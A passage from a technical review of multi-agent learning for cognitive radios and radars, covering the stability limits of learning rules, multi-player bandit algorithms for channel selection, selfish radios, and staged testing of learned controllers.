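Two radios would rarely get stuck in this way. In *Family of Chaotic Maps from Game Theory* (2018), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues proved that two players who start with even slightly different probabilities always end up on separate options, whatever the step size. The cycle can therefore occur only if both radios start identically and receive identical information. Radios with the same factory settings do start identically, but real radios usually diverge because each learns from its own random successes and failures.

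### How far the assumptions matter

A large group is harder to stabilize, but the limit on its size also depends on the radios' starting probabilities. If half of 100 radios initially choose channel 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the group is much steadier than if all of them start at 0.5, because a radio with a strong preference changes its probability less in response to the same cost. In the formula, the average of p(1 − p) over the radios' individual probabilities p replaces b(1 − b). Here that average is 0.09 instead of 0.25, which raises the limit from 75 radios to 210. However, the group also responds only 36% as strongly when conditions change.

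The radios in the model also share one step size, which products from different manufacturers would not. For radios that start near 50/50, the average of ln(1/(1 − e)) over the group sets the limit. Sixty radios with a step size of 0.1 settle. If a software update raises half of them to 0.2, the limit drops to 48 radios and all 60 begin to swing, including those whose software did not change. Chotibut and colleagues also found irregular behaviour when they simulated groups with two different step sizes. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) reports that letting each learner adjust its own step size does not eliminate the chaos either.

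The units and shape of the cost matter as much as the step size. The limit of 75 applies when each channel's cost is half the number of radios on it. If the cost is the full number, the limit is 37. Changing the reward from seconds to milliseconds without adjusting the step size makes every radio react a thousand times as strongly. Steeper costs lower the limit further. Piliouras and colleagues analysed two equal options whose cost is the load raised to the power p, and proved that the equilibrium is stable only while N^p × ln(1/(1 − e)) stays below 2^(p+1)/p, where N is the number of radios and e is the step size. If the cost is the square of the number of radios, a step size of 0.1 is stable with six radios but not with seven. Far above the limit, the total cost approaches 2^p times the minimum, which is four times in this example. Delay on a busy channel often rises faster than the load,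 so the linear model is optimistic.

The proofs above also assume that each radio learns the cost of both channels after every round. A real radio normally learns only about the channel it used, unless it spends time measuring the other one. Without that measurement, its estimates are noisier and partly out of date, and the proofs do not cover that case.

Chotibut and colleagues do not consider delay, but the slope calculation extends to it. If every radio acts on costs that are one round old, the next deviation is d − k × (the previous d). The deviation shrinks only if k is below 1, so the delay halves the limit, from 75 radios to 37. With costs two rounds old, the limit is 23. A one-round delay also lengthens each full swing in load near the limit, from two rounds to about six. The length of the swing can therefore help an engineer tell whether the radios are using stale measurements or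 too large a step size.

Delays do less harm if they vary at random from radio to radio. In one example, each radio's cost information is equally likely to be zero, one or two rounds old, and its age is redrawn every round. The average age is still one round, but the limit rises from 37 radios to 56 because the radios no longer all react to the same old measurement at once.

### What slower learning costs

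Under this model, the designer could remedy the instability by reducing the step size or by letting only a random fraction of the radios update in each round. If a fraction q updates, and each uses only the latest costs, the response k falls to qk. The table compares the two remedies on equal channels. The last column shows how long a lightly loaded site with ten radios takes to halve a small imbalance.

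| Step size | Radios updating each round | Largest stable group | Rounds to halve an imbalance among 10 radios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | 75 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | All | 155 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | A random half | 151 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | All | 795 | 27 |
| 0.1 | A random tenth | 759 | 26 |

The two remedies have almost the same tradeoff. Either can allow a group ten times as large, but makes a small group take more than ten times as long to respond. Staggering has the practical advantage that it also prevents identical radios from moving in step, and each radio can do it with a random timer. However, a radio that updates in only a tenth of rounds waits ten rounds on average before it reacts to anything, including a sudden loss of its own channel. A designer may want to let radios bypass the timer in such emergencies, but then an event that hits many radios at once will make them all move together.

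In principle, a designer could choose a step size that is both fast and stable. For 100 radios, a step size of about 0.039 makes k equal to 1 and removes nearly all of a small imbalance in one round. Piliouras and colleagues object that such a choice requires each learner to know the total number of learners and the exact shape of the costs. With the same step size, ten radios would need almost seven rounds to halve an imbalance, and a group of more than 200 would be unstable. If a product must work at sites of unknown size, the safe choice is to set the step size for the largest expected group and accept slower responses in smaller ones.

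Shrinking the step size over time avoids having to choose a single value, but it has drawbacks. If the step size in round n is 1/√n, a group of 100 radios becomes stable after about 170 rounds and a group of 1,000 after about 15,750, and by then the learners hardly respond to new information. Chotibut and colleagues also proved that the instability can last forever if the population keeps growing in proportion to √n.

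Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan, whose work Chotibut and colleagues cite, simulated 20 mobile devices choosing among three networks. Multiplicative weights and EXP3, a related rule for learners that see only the result of the option they chose, failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than a simple greedy rule. Appavoo and colleagues mainly blamed EXP3's slow stabilisation. The simulation is therefore better evidence that slow learning can hurt performance than it is for the overshooting in the two-channel model.

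Changing the form of the learning rule can also help. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that if learners multiply each probability by (1 − e × cost) instead of (1 − e)^cost, the expected potential falls in every round until play stops changing. The proof covers all congestion games, and the learners may update simultaneously and use different step sizes. In their two-player example, this version settles at the same step size that makes the usual version cycle. The only restriction is that e × cost must always stay below 1. For 100 radios whose cost can reach 50, the step size must be below 0.02, where the usual version would be stable too. The new rule is therefore no faster for a large group, but if the designer enforces the restriction, its guarantee covers far more than two channels.

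Learners could also gradually forget old costs. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that this can prevent chaos, and *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) adds that it does so only under certain conditions. Even without chaos, the radios may not settle. If they remember only the last round, a higher share of them on channel 1 always leads to a lower share there in the next round. This rule cannot produce chaos, but it can still send the whole group back and forth between two channels.

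### Li's proof for two radios

Learners can also settle without exchanging messages. *Multi-agent Q-Learning of Channel Selection in Multi-user Cognitive Radio Systems* (Li, 2009) studies two radios that learn to share two channels. A radio receives a fixed reward if it is alone on its channel and nothing if both radios choose the same one. Each radio updates only the Q-value of the channel it has just used. It picks a channel with probability proportional to exp(Q/γ), where the temperature γ controls how often it tries the channel with the lower Q-value. This randomness can break the kind of tie that kept the two learners in the earlier example colliding.

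Li's proof replaces the random updates with their average effect, a standard method when step sizes shrink over time. It then shows that the four values always get closer to a resting point, where each value equals the average reward it predicts. The proof assumes that the rewards never change, that no existing user occupies either channel, and that every reward is less than 2γ.

This last condition is a serious limitation. Li argues that it can be dropped because rewards can always be scaled down. But scaling down the rewards at the same temperature makes the radios explore more, which changes how they learn, and scaling down the temperature as well makes the condition no easier to meet. If all rewards are equal and below 2γ, the gap between each radio's two values at a resting point must be smaller than the other radio's gap, which is impossible unless both gaps are zero. So at the only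 resting point, both radios choose at random and collide half the time. For equal rewards, the proof therefore guarantees convergence only to this point, which the radios were supposed to avoid.

Li's simulations are more encouraging. They used temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01, where the proof would apply only if rewards were below 0.2 and 0.02 respectively. In the examples shown, the radios moved away from states where both preferred the same channel and towards separate channels. They learned faster with lower temperatures and larger initial step sizes. The evidence that Q-learning separates two radios therefore comes mainly from simulation, and it does not extend to large groups.

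The step size in these simulations shrank in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Li notes that a practical radio may not be able to let it shrink to zero, because new users arrive and channel quality changes, so the designer has to set a minimum for both the step size and the rate of exploration. With a minimum step size of 0.4 and a minimum exploration rate of 0.2, even two radios on two channels fluctuated substantially.

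## Checking what each radio can learn from a failed transmission

No existing user occupied either channel in Li's two-radio case, so a transmission that earned no reward must have collided with the other radio's. Real radios often can't determine the cause of a failure this way, because a transmission can also fail when the signal is too weak or an existing user is transmitting, and the radio may detect only that no acknowledgement arrived.

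The right response to a failed transmission depends on its cause. A radio should leave a poor channel and keep off one that an existing user needs, but if the cause is another learner, the two only have to choose different channels. A radio cannot tell these causes apart by counting failures. For example, a radio that succeeds 54% of the time could be alone on a channel that works 54% of the time, or on one that works 90% of the time but that a neighbour also uses in a random 40% of rounds.

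### The multi-player bandit

Researchers study this problem as a multi-player bandit. M radios share K channels, with M no larger than K, and each radio picks one channel per round. Channel k works in each round with probability μ_k. A radio receives a reward of 1 if it is alone on a working channel. If several radios pick the same channel, they all receive 0.

Regret after T rounds = T × (sum of the M highest μ_k) − total reward of all the radios

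Regret is now measured against the best plan for the whole group rather than one radio's best fixed channel. If three channels work with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the best plan for two radios earns an average of 1.4 per round. Two radios that always collide earn nothing, so their regret reaches 7,000 after 5,000 rounds. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, indicates a permanent fault, while regret that grows like log T means the average loss per round fades away.

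What a radio observes determines which algorithms it can use. Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, treat several levels of feedback, and later work adds to them. Three cases matter most:

- The radio senses the channel before transmitting. If the channel is free and the transmission still fails, the radio infers a collision.
- The radio learns afterwards whether a collision occurred, for example from a report by the receiver.
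- The radio sees only its reward. Besson and Kaufmann's example is Internet of Things networks such as LoRaWAN, whose devices transmit without sensing and then wait for an acknowledgement.

Sensing makes the problem much easier. In Besson and Kaufmann's MCTopM algorithm, each radio estimates channel quality from sensing alone, so collisions do not distort its estimates. It picks one of the M channels that look best and picks again at random after a collision. After a round without a collision, it stays on that channel and ignores later collisions until the channel drops out of its best M. Besson and Kaufmann proved that regret and the number of channel changes grow only like log T if every radio runs the algorithm and knows M. The proof assumes perfect sensing, so it does not cover transmitters that a radio cannot hear.

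### How Selfish locks radios together

For radios that see only their reward, Besson and Kaufmann studied a simple algorithm called Selfish. Each radio runs an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule, as if it were alone:

1. For each channel, compute the average reward so far, counting every failure as 0 whatever its cause.
2. Add a bonus of √(ln t / 2n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the radio has tried that channel. The bonus makes the radio return to channels it has rarely tried.
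3. Transmit on the channel with the highest total, choosing at random if there is a tie.
4. Record the reward and repeat.

Selfish treats a collision like any other failed transmission. Collisions lower a crowded channel's average, which tends to move the radios onto different channels without their knowing M. In simulations with nine channels, Selfish usually beat an older method that used both sensing and M.

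With few channels, however, it sometimes failed completely. Besson and Kaufmann ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds on channels with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With a refined bonus called kl-UCB, the regret reached at least 5,000 in 17 runs with two radios and in 11 runs with three. With the simpler bonus above, 325 of 1,000 runs went badly.

The table traces such a failure with two radios, a good channel A that works 90% of the time, and a bad channel B that works 10% of the time.

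| Round | Radio 1 | Radio 2 | Successes on A, in both records | Successes on B, in both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, succeeds | B, fails | Records differ | Records differ |
| 2 | B, fails | A, succeeds | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | A, collides | A, collides | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | A, collides | A, collides | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | B, collides | B, collides | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 6 | A, collides | A, collides | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

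In the first two rounds, each radio tries each channel once, succeeding on the good channel and failing on the bad one. The radios then hold identical records, so they keep choosing the same channel and colliding, like the two identical learners in the earlier example. The probability of this start is ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.328, because the radios must begin on different channels and all four trials must go as expected.

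Besson and Kaufmann could not prove that radios in this state stay locked forever, but the radios always did in their numerical experiments. Trinh and Combes (2021), in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits*, cite a 2019 proof that the regret of Selfish with the simpler bonus can grow in proportion to T.

Besson and Kaufmann warn that average regret can hide these rare failures, so a tester should look at every run. If 1.1% of runs fail, a batch of 50 will contain no failure 57% of the time, and it takes 271 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Simulations support the conjecture that failures become rarer with more radios and channels. A small site may therefore be a harder test than a large one, whereas multiplicative weights has a limit on how large the group can be.

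### Repairs for radios that see only their reward

Trinh and Combes break the symmetry by adding a little noise. In round t, each radio adds Z/t to each channel's total, where Z is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If the radios in the trace above did this, they would probably separate within a few rounds. By round 5, the totals for A and B differ by 0.02, but the noise typically changes that difference by about 0.28, so each radio's choice is close to a coin toss.

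In Trinh and Combes's simulation of two radios on channels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, plain Selfish got stuck in almost 200 of 500 runs of 10,000 rounds. The randomised version's regret never exceeded 1,000. With five radios and ten poor channels, its regret was 200 times smaller than EC-SIC's, an algorithm with a proven guarantee. It did worse than another algorithm when all the channels were equal, but better when they differed slightly. Trinh and Combes could prove good performance only for a single radio, which includes the case where all its neighbours stay on fixed channels.

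*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) gave the first proofs for groups of radios that observe only their rewards. Its main idea is to make the collision rate predictable. When M radios each pick among K channels uniformly at random, a radio avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/K)^(M−1), so it can divide its average reward on a channel by this number to estimate the channel's quality. With two radios and three channels, the number is 2/3, so an average reward of 0.6 implies a quality of 0.9.

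The algorithm has four phases. A radio first picks channels at random until it can tell the best M from the rest. It then keeps picking at random for 24 times as long, because stopping early would spoil its neighbours' estimates. Next it picks at random among the best M channels until it receives a reward, which proves that it was alone on that channel. Finally, it stays on that channel for the rest of the run. The regret is at most proportional to MK log(T)/Δ², where Δ is the difference in quality between the Mth and the (M+1)th best channels.

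This guarantee requires long random phases. Trinh and Combes calculated that even in an easy case, with two radios, three channels and Δ = 0.5, these phases would take up more than 1.2 million of 2 million rounds. The method also depends on every radio following it. If a neighbour stays on one channel from the start, the radio rates that channel at zero and overrates the others by half. An error in M does lasting harm. Suppose three radios share channels with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but their software assumes there are two radios. Two of them occupy the best channels, and the third keeps colliding with one or the other. The total reward is then 0.7 per round, whereas one channel each would have given 1.5.

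### Channels that change without a pattern

All these methods assume that each channel's quality stays constant on average. If it can change arbitrarily, radios need to keep coordinating, and they can signal each other only by colliding deliberately. *On No-Sensing Adversarial Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision Communications* (Shi and Shen, 2020) uses a collision to send a 1 and no collision to send a 0. A 1 is always received correctly, but a failed channel can turn a 0 into a 1, so the paper adds error-correcting codes. A radio that still misreads a message may lose synchronization with the others and collide throughout the next phase. The paper's regret bounds therefore depend on how long or how often channels fail.

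*Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) removed that dependence. In Gan's scheme, the receiver learns only from its successes, each of which shows that the sender stayed away. Repeated channel failures can delay a message indefinitely, but the radios lose no reward while no channel works. The regret grows roughly as √T, so it increases about tenfold when the radios run 100 times as long. This refutes a 2020 conjecture that two radios without collision information or shared randomness could do no better than T^(2/3).

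The proof shows what is possible, but it is not a practical design. With Gan's constants, two radios on three channels would keep fixed, preassigned channels in any run shorter than about 22 million rounds. In longer runs, they would need a shared table with more than 10³⁰ entries, and its size would grow roughly as T^4.5.

The table compares what the methods require, apart from the number of channels.

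| Algorithm | What the radio observes | What it must know | Must every radio run it? | Evidence for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTopM | Channel state and collisions | M | Yes | Proof, simulation |
| Selfish | Reward | Nothing | No | Simulation, with lock-ins |
| Randomised Selfish | Reward | Nothing | No | Simulation |
| Lugosi and Mehrabian's four phases | Reward | M and T | Yes | Proof |
| Gan's scheme | Reward | M, T, its own number, a common clock and table | Yes | Proof |

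Even Gan's guarantee requires that the channels' behaviour does not depend on what the radios do. Gan cites a 2020 proof that, without this assumption, two radios on three channels may suffer regret proportional to T under any strategy without shared randomness, even when they see every collision. Shi and Shen consider the assumption reasonable because outside factors usually cause changes in channel quality. It is much less reasonable when the outside factor is another manufacturer's learned controller, which responds to the radios' choices.

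### Radios that depart from the protocol

A manufacturer may also program its radios to take more than their share. In *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, Boursier and Perchet (2020) proved that if radios observe only their rewards, no protocol can guarantee both low regret and almost no gain for a selfish radio that departs from it.

If two radios share the channels with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and radio 1 always transmits on the best one, radio 2 receives nothing whenever it tries that channel. Radio 2 can't distinguish this from being alone with a dead channel, which low regret would require it to give up. It therefore gives up the best channel, and radio 1 earns 0.9 per round. If the two had taken turns on the best two channels, each would have earned 0.7.

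Sensing removes the ambiguity, because radio 2 can then tell that the channel works and that another radio is using it. In Boursier and Perchet's algorithm, the radios estimate M from how often they collide, then rotate through the best M channels. Radio 2 keeps taking its turn on the best channel, so a radio that stays there collides half the time and earns only 0.45. Boursier and Perchet proved that both the group's regret and the most that a selfish radio can gain grow only logarithmically with T.

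When radios see every collision, they can also exchange messages through deliberate collisions and detect tampering. The receiver repeats each message to its sender. A selfish radio can add collisions but cannot remove them, so a changed message never comes back in its original form. When the sender detects a change, all the radios punish the unidentified culprit for the rest of the run by colliding more often on the better channels. Like the permanent punishment in Etkin and colleagues' band-splitting scheme, this would be risky in a product because the proof assumes that collision reports are never wrong.

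A second impossibility result applies when channel quality differs from radio to radio, as it normally does for radios in different places. No protocol can then guarantee both robustness and low regret compared with the best assignment, even when radios see both channel states and collisions. The best assignment gives a contested channel to the radio that needs it most, so a radio can gain by behaving as if no other channel works for it. Boursier and Perchet therefore use a more modest target, in which radios choose channels in a random order, and they reach it only when quality differs slightly between radios.

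To protect itself against jammers, a radio should abandon a jammed channel, but a selfish radio can then pretend to be a jammer and keep the channel for itself. A designer must therefore decide whether jammers or selfish radios are the greater threat, or find a way to tell them apart.

### Radios that arrive and leave

Even without selfish radios, a policy that has settled can fail when a neighbour leaves. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the policy called Selfish. Radio 1 occupies the better of two channels. Radio 2 arrives later, always fails on that channel, and retries it less and less often. When radio 1 leaves, radio 2 may not notice for a large part of the run. With the simple bonus described earlier, a radio that earns 0.5 on its own channel would try a channel that has always failed at about round 600,000, and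 not again until about round 990,000.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, lists the channels that other radios seem to occupy and keeps testing them at a low rate. It needs no common clock, but each radio must detect collisions and know an upper limit on the number of active radios, which can be at most half the number of channels. They proved that ACE's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. However, the constants in the proof make ACE slow to react. With 20 channels, ten radios and 2 million rounds, a settled radio needs about 1,175 successful tests before it treats a channel as free, which takes around 420,000 rounds. A product would probably need lower thresholds, which the proof does not cover.

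Simulations of the randomised Selfish algorithm seem to conflict. In Trinh and Combes's tests with arrivals and departures, it achieved 91–97% of the best possible reward. In Fan and colleagues' tests, its regret began to climb steeply, especially when radios on the best channels left midway. The results probably differ because of how long the radios stayed. Trinh and Combes's radios stayed for 500 to 10,000 rounds on average, so new radios with no history kept replacing old ones. Fan and colleagues' radios stayed much longer and had almost stopped testing other channels. Engineers should therefore test departures after radios have run for as long as they ever will without a reset.

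Many devices also stay in place but transmit only occasionally. Several of them can share a channel, so the M best channels are the wrong benchmark. If each device is active in a random 20% of rounds, a perfect channel carries a successful transmission in 20% of rounds with one device and in 41% with four. Adding a fifth device leaves the total unchanged, and adding a sixth reduces it.

*Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) proves that finding the best allocation is NP-hard when devices are active at different rates, even for a planner that knows every rate and every channel. This means no known method solves all such problems efficiently. A greedy planner, which places each device where it adds most to the total, always achieves at least 37% of the best total, or 61% if it places the most active devices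 first. If the devices choose selfishly, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best allocation, unless the channel qualities and the total activity stay within certain limits.

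## Testing the radios together

Real products rarely meet all the assumptions behind the proofs described so far, and most neural-network controllers have no convergence proof. Engineers therefore have to run the radios together before trusting them. The tests should get harder one step at a time, so that when something goes wrong, the latest change is the likely cause.

### The test sequence and what to measure

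A practical sequence has six stages.

1. One radio alone among background signals. The result is the baseline for every later stage.
2. Several copies of the same radio. Some runs should start all the copies in exactly the same state, because identical radios can lock together, and other runs should start them at random.
3. Mixed algorithms. The mix should include a fixed rule, an older version of the same software and a radio with a different reward.
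4. Rising density. The mix stays the same while the number of radios grows past the largest group the product will ever meet. The limit can be sharp, as it was between 75 and 76 radios in the two-channel model of joint learning.
5. Arrivals and departures. At least one radio should leave the best channel late in a long run.
6. Delayed or faulty observations. The tester holds back measurements by one or two rounds, drops some acknowledgements, and hides one transmitter from some of the radios.

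Five measures cover most of the faults described in earlier sections.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of transmissions or bandwidth lost, counting existing users and other adaptive radios separately | Poor coordination, harm to existing users |
| Worst-served user | Throughput of the radio that gets least | Starvation |
| Rate of setting changes | Changes per radio per minute | Oscillation, cascades |
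| Recovery time | Time from a disturbance until service returns to its old level and stays there | Slow relearning |
| Spread across random seeds | The worst run and the range over many runs | Rare lock-ins |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so each seed gives a different but repeatable run. If a fault affects one run in five, a test with three seeds will miss it about half the time. Rare lock-ins like those of the Selfish algorithm can take hundreds of runs to find.

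Running two simple alternatives at each stage also helps. In one, every radio keeps one randomly chosen setting throughout. In the other, an engineer gives each radio its own slice of the band. If the learned controllers can't beat these, the adaptation is not worth its risks.

### Radars in a 100 MHz band

Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026) carried out the early stages of such a sequence in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, using cognitive radars, which choose their own frequencies much as cognitive radios do. They simulated one to five radars sharing a 100 MHz band with other signals. Software generated some of these signals, and the team recorded the others over the air in two campus buildings (a radar laboratory and a student union) at 2.4–2.5 GHz and 2.59–2.69 GHz.

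Each radar sends a pulse lasting about 10 microseconds and then listens for echoes for 19 times as long. Before each pulse it chooses a centre frequency and a bandwidth. It can see which parts of the band are in use but not who is using them, and it exchanges no messages. Its reward is roughly

reward = clean bandwidth − 30.3 × colliding bandwidth − penalties for changing settings

The penalties for changing settings are there because a radar measures speed by comparing successive pulses, and the comparison is less precise if their frequency or bandwidth changes.

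Two of the controllers follow fixed rules, and the others learn. Sense-and-avoid transmits across the widest free stretch in the latest snapshot of the band. The random fixed setting uses a bandwidth of 10 to 30 MHz and a position in the band, both chosen at random at the start and then kept. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network and a limited set of settings to choose from. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy directly and keeps each adjustment small. Elliott and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, uses a network with a memory of past observations, while a second process, modelled on evolution, tunes the step size and other learning settings. The learning radars trained on 80% of each recording and had stopped exploring by the test, which used the remaining 20%.

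For a single radar, sense-and-avoid earned the highest reward in all five data sets. The background changes slowly enough that the latest snapshot usually predicts the next one well. The table shows collisions in the 2.4 GHz laboratory data when three radars shared the band, measured as the average colliding bandwidth per radar, apparently in megahertz.

| Radars | Controller | Collisions, one radar | Collisions, three radars | Bandwidth, one radar (MHz) | Bandwidth, three radars (MHz) |
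|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-and-avoid | Fixed | 0.22 | 40.7 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| PPO | Learned | 2.75 | 13.9 | 60.2 | 42.6 |
| DQN | Learned | 0.49 | 3.18 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| M-FOS | Learned | 0.41 | 2.02 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| M-FOS without tuning | Learned | 1.08 | 2.33 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| One each of PPO, DQN and M-FOS | Learned | – | 1.20 | – | 12.8 |

Sense-and-avoid was the best controller for a single radar, so an engineer who had tested only single radars would have chosen it. With three radars, it was by far the worst. Its collisions rose 189-fold, while those of M-FOS and PPO rose about fivefold.

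### The rule that reserves spectrum between pulses

Much of that jump comes from how the simulator defines a collision. After a radar transmits, the simulator reserves that radar's part of the band until its next pulse. If a second radar transmits there in the meantime, it receives the full collision penalty, even though the first radar is silent then. The first radar receives only a thirtieth of that penalty.

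The rule makes sense for radar because the first radar is still receiving echoes between pulses. The gap of about 205 microseconds gives echoes time to return from objects up to 30 km away, and another radar's pulse could drown them out. But sense-and-avoid cannot detect a reservation. It checks a single snapshot, and any other radar transmits in only one snapshot out of 20, so the reserved spectrum usually looks free. All three copies also measure the same background, so they choose nearly the same widest gap. Their actual pulses rarely overlap, though, because the radars start at random times within the interval.

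The figure of 40.7 therefore applies to devices that need quiet between their own transmissions. Data radios that need the channel only while sending would suffer much less from the same behaviour. The comparison also favours the learned radars, which see a series of recent snapshots. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that a longer history could partly fix sense-and-avoid but did not test this. A rule that remembered the last 20 snapshots would make the comparison fairer and take only a few lines of code.

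Reservations also go to whichever radar arrives first. If the DQN radar starts before the others, generally only the others are penalized for overlapping with it. A radar's score therefore depends partly on the starting order, which a tester should vary from run to run.

Rewards are a poor basis for comparing one radar with three. Three M-FOS radars had five times the collisions of one alone, yet their average reward was better (−0.05 instead of −0.11). Even among the groups of three, the sense-and-avoid radars lost about 20 times as much reward per unit of collision as the PPO radars. Each pulse interval contains 20 snapshots, so some published rewards may be averaged per pulse and others per snapshot. The collision figures do not seem to have this problem.

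### How the learned radars avoided one another

The radars learned to share the band. In a run with one PPO, one DQN and one M-FOS radar, Elliott and colleagues' plots of the band show all three avoiding each other, although they exchanged no messages and had no common algorithm or central controller. In the laboratory data at 2.4 GHz, this mixed group also had fewer collisions than three copies of any single method. That is encouraging for bands shared by several manufacturers' products, but the mixed group's figures are averages over only two runs.

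PPO radars settled faster in a group if they had already trained alone. They needed about 110,000 processing intervals of 256 pulses each, compared with 300,000 for untrained radars. Solo training is therefore useful, even though solo test results are a poor guide to how radars behave in a group.

The M-FOS radars avoided collisions largely by using less spectrum. The simulator requires a learned radar to use at least about 10 MHz, and groups of three M-FOS radars ended up at or very near this minimum in both the laboratory data and the simulated band. This follows from how the reward is calculated. If a stretch of spectrum has a probability p of causing a collision, each megahertz used adds 1 − p to the reward and subtracts 30.3p on average, so using it raises the reward only when p is below 1/31.3, or about 3.2%. Without the minimum, a radar in a crowded band would do best by not transmitting.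 Every learned radar that Elliott and colleagues tested alone had a negative average reward, whereas not transmitting would have scored zero.

Narrowing a radar's band worsens its range resolution. The radar can separate two objects only if their distances from it differ by at least the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, which is about 2.5 metres at 61 MHz and 15 metres at 10 MHz. An operator who measured only collisions would miss this loss of resolution.

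The M-FOS radars also nearly stopped adapting. In the laboratory group at 2.4 GHz, their centre frequency moved by an average of 0.09 MHz between pulses, compared with 15.6 MHz for sense-and-avoid and 24.5 MHz for DQN. Such small changes are good for measuring speed. But when three radars each hold about 10 MHz in a 100 MHz band, the result is close to a fixed channel plan, which an engineer could have written in advance. Elliott and colleagues did not include such a plan in the comparison.

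The largest test, in which one radar of each type shared the band, did include the random fixed setting. The table shows each radar's total reward, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Radar | Controller | 2.4 GHz laboratory | 2.59 GHz laboratory | Simulated band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed setting | Fixed | −7,713 | −15,196 | −4,386 |
| Sense-and-avoid | Fixed | −125,317 | −133,174 | −217,405 |
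| PPO | Learned | −6,603 | −10,690 | −27,498 |
| DQN | Learned | −11,894 | −14,001 | −6,495 |
| M-FOS | Learned | −1,213 | −9,599 | −1,049 |

M-FOS did best each time, though only narrowly at 2.59 GHz. The radar that never adapted beat DQN at 2.4 GHz, and in the simulated band it beat both DQN and PPO. It incurs no penalty for changing settings, and the others can learn to avoid it because it never moves. Its fixed position in the band may also have been a lucky one. Elliott and colleagues describe this test as representative but do not report a spread across seeds, so a run with a different seed could change the ranking. The number of radars and the mix of controllers changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

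The most important limitation is that the recorded signals could not react to the radars. A real Wi-Fi station that detects a radar pulse may wait, retransmit or move to another channel, and its neighbours may then do the same. The radars could learn to avoid the recorded traffic, but the tests could not show whether they would disrupt live traffic or set off a chain of changes. The collision figure also combines overlaps with the recorded users and overlaps between radars, even though the recordings represent users with prior rights.

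The recordings are also short. The main laboratory recording contains a million snapshots over about ten seconds, and the test used two seconds of it. That is long enough to count collisions but too short to reveal slow drift. No radars joined or left the group during the test. Elliott and colleagues call the work an intermediate step towards live tests.

### Radios that fall silent or forget

*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Cognitive Radio Applications* (Vangaru, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier software testbed that simulated ten channels, on which each radio learned its own policy. Some radios had to find a free channel and others had to jam a particular transmitter. As in Szczech and colleagues' simulation, the rewards were 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for staying idle. The simulator allowed radios to stay silent, and these rewards made silence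 attractive.

Four jamming radios reached the highest possible score against transmitters that never changed channel, whichever of the four learning algorithms they used. In the next test, two radios faced a target that hopped between channels in a regular pattern. With two of the algorithms, both radios learned to stop transmitting. This was rational because a random guess among ten channels earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A tester who counted only collisions or interference would rate a silent radio as perfect, so tests should also measure how well the worst-served user does.

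DQN failed differently. It quickly learned to follow the hopping transmitter, but its score collapsed at around episode 600. It had then taken 60,000 steps, exactly the number of past experiences it could store. Vangaru and colleagues think it began to discard old examples it still needed. It appeared to relearn the task later, but a similar collapse occurred when two radios were looking for free channels. Tests should run longer than it takes to fill every memory in the controller, since a test that stopped at episode 500 would have missed this fault.

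In the hardest scenario, four radios had different goals, some of which conflicted directly. No algorithm found a fully optimal policy. DQN came close, but its score kept dipping when radios looking for free channels interfered with hopping transmitters. With the other three algorithms, some radios learned their task perfectly while others stayed silent or performed erratically. Vangaru and colleagues plot the sum of all four rewards, which can hide such differences. A score of 300 out of 400 could mean three perfect radios and a silent one, or four radios that each fail in one step out of eight.

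### Learning in phases

Deep Q-learning can also fail to settle from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed and Uncoordinated Cognitive Radios Resource Allocation* (Tondwalkar and Kwasinski, 2022) simulates two radio links that learn to set their transmit power while sharing a band with an existing network. Each link is rewarded for high throughput, but the reward drops to zero if interference changes the throughput of the nearest existing link by more than 5%.

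With standard deep Q-learning, each radio's experiments made the other's measurements unreliable. In the paper's example, one radio often tried powers that broke the 5% limit. The other then received zero reward for powers that would otherwise have been safe. Its estimates for several powers became indistinguishable, and its final choice was practically random.

Tondwalkar and Kwasinski address this by keeping each radio's behaviour nearly constant for long enough that the other can measure it. They divide learning into phases. During a phase, a radio mostly follows its current policy but occasionally tries another power. It can change its policy only at the end of the phase, and even then it keeps the old one with a set probability, so the two radios do not always change together. On the same example with the same settings, this version found the best combination of powers.

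*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Uncoordinated Cognitive Radios Resource Allocation* (Tondwalkar and Kwasinski, 2019) describes an earlier version, which found the best combination in nearly 70% of simulated layouts and averaged within 3% of the best possible performance. The 2022 version reached 99% after 1,500 phases, partly because the radios make four short attempts from different random starts and continue with the most successful one. In about 4% of layouts, swapping the two radios' powers gave almost the same reward as the best combination, and without these attempts the learners could get stuck on the swapped powers.

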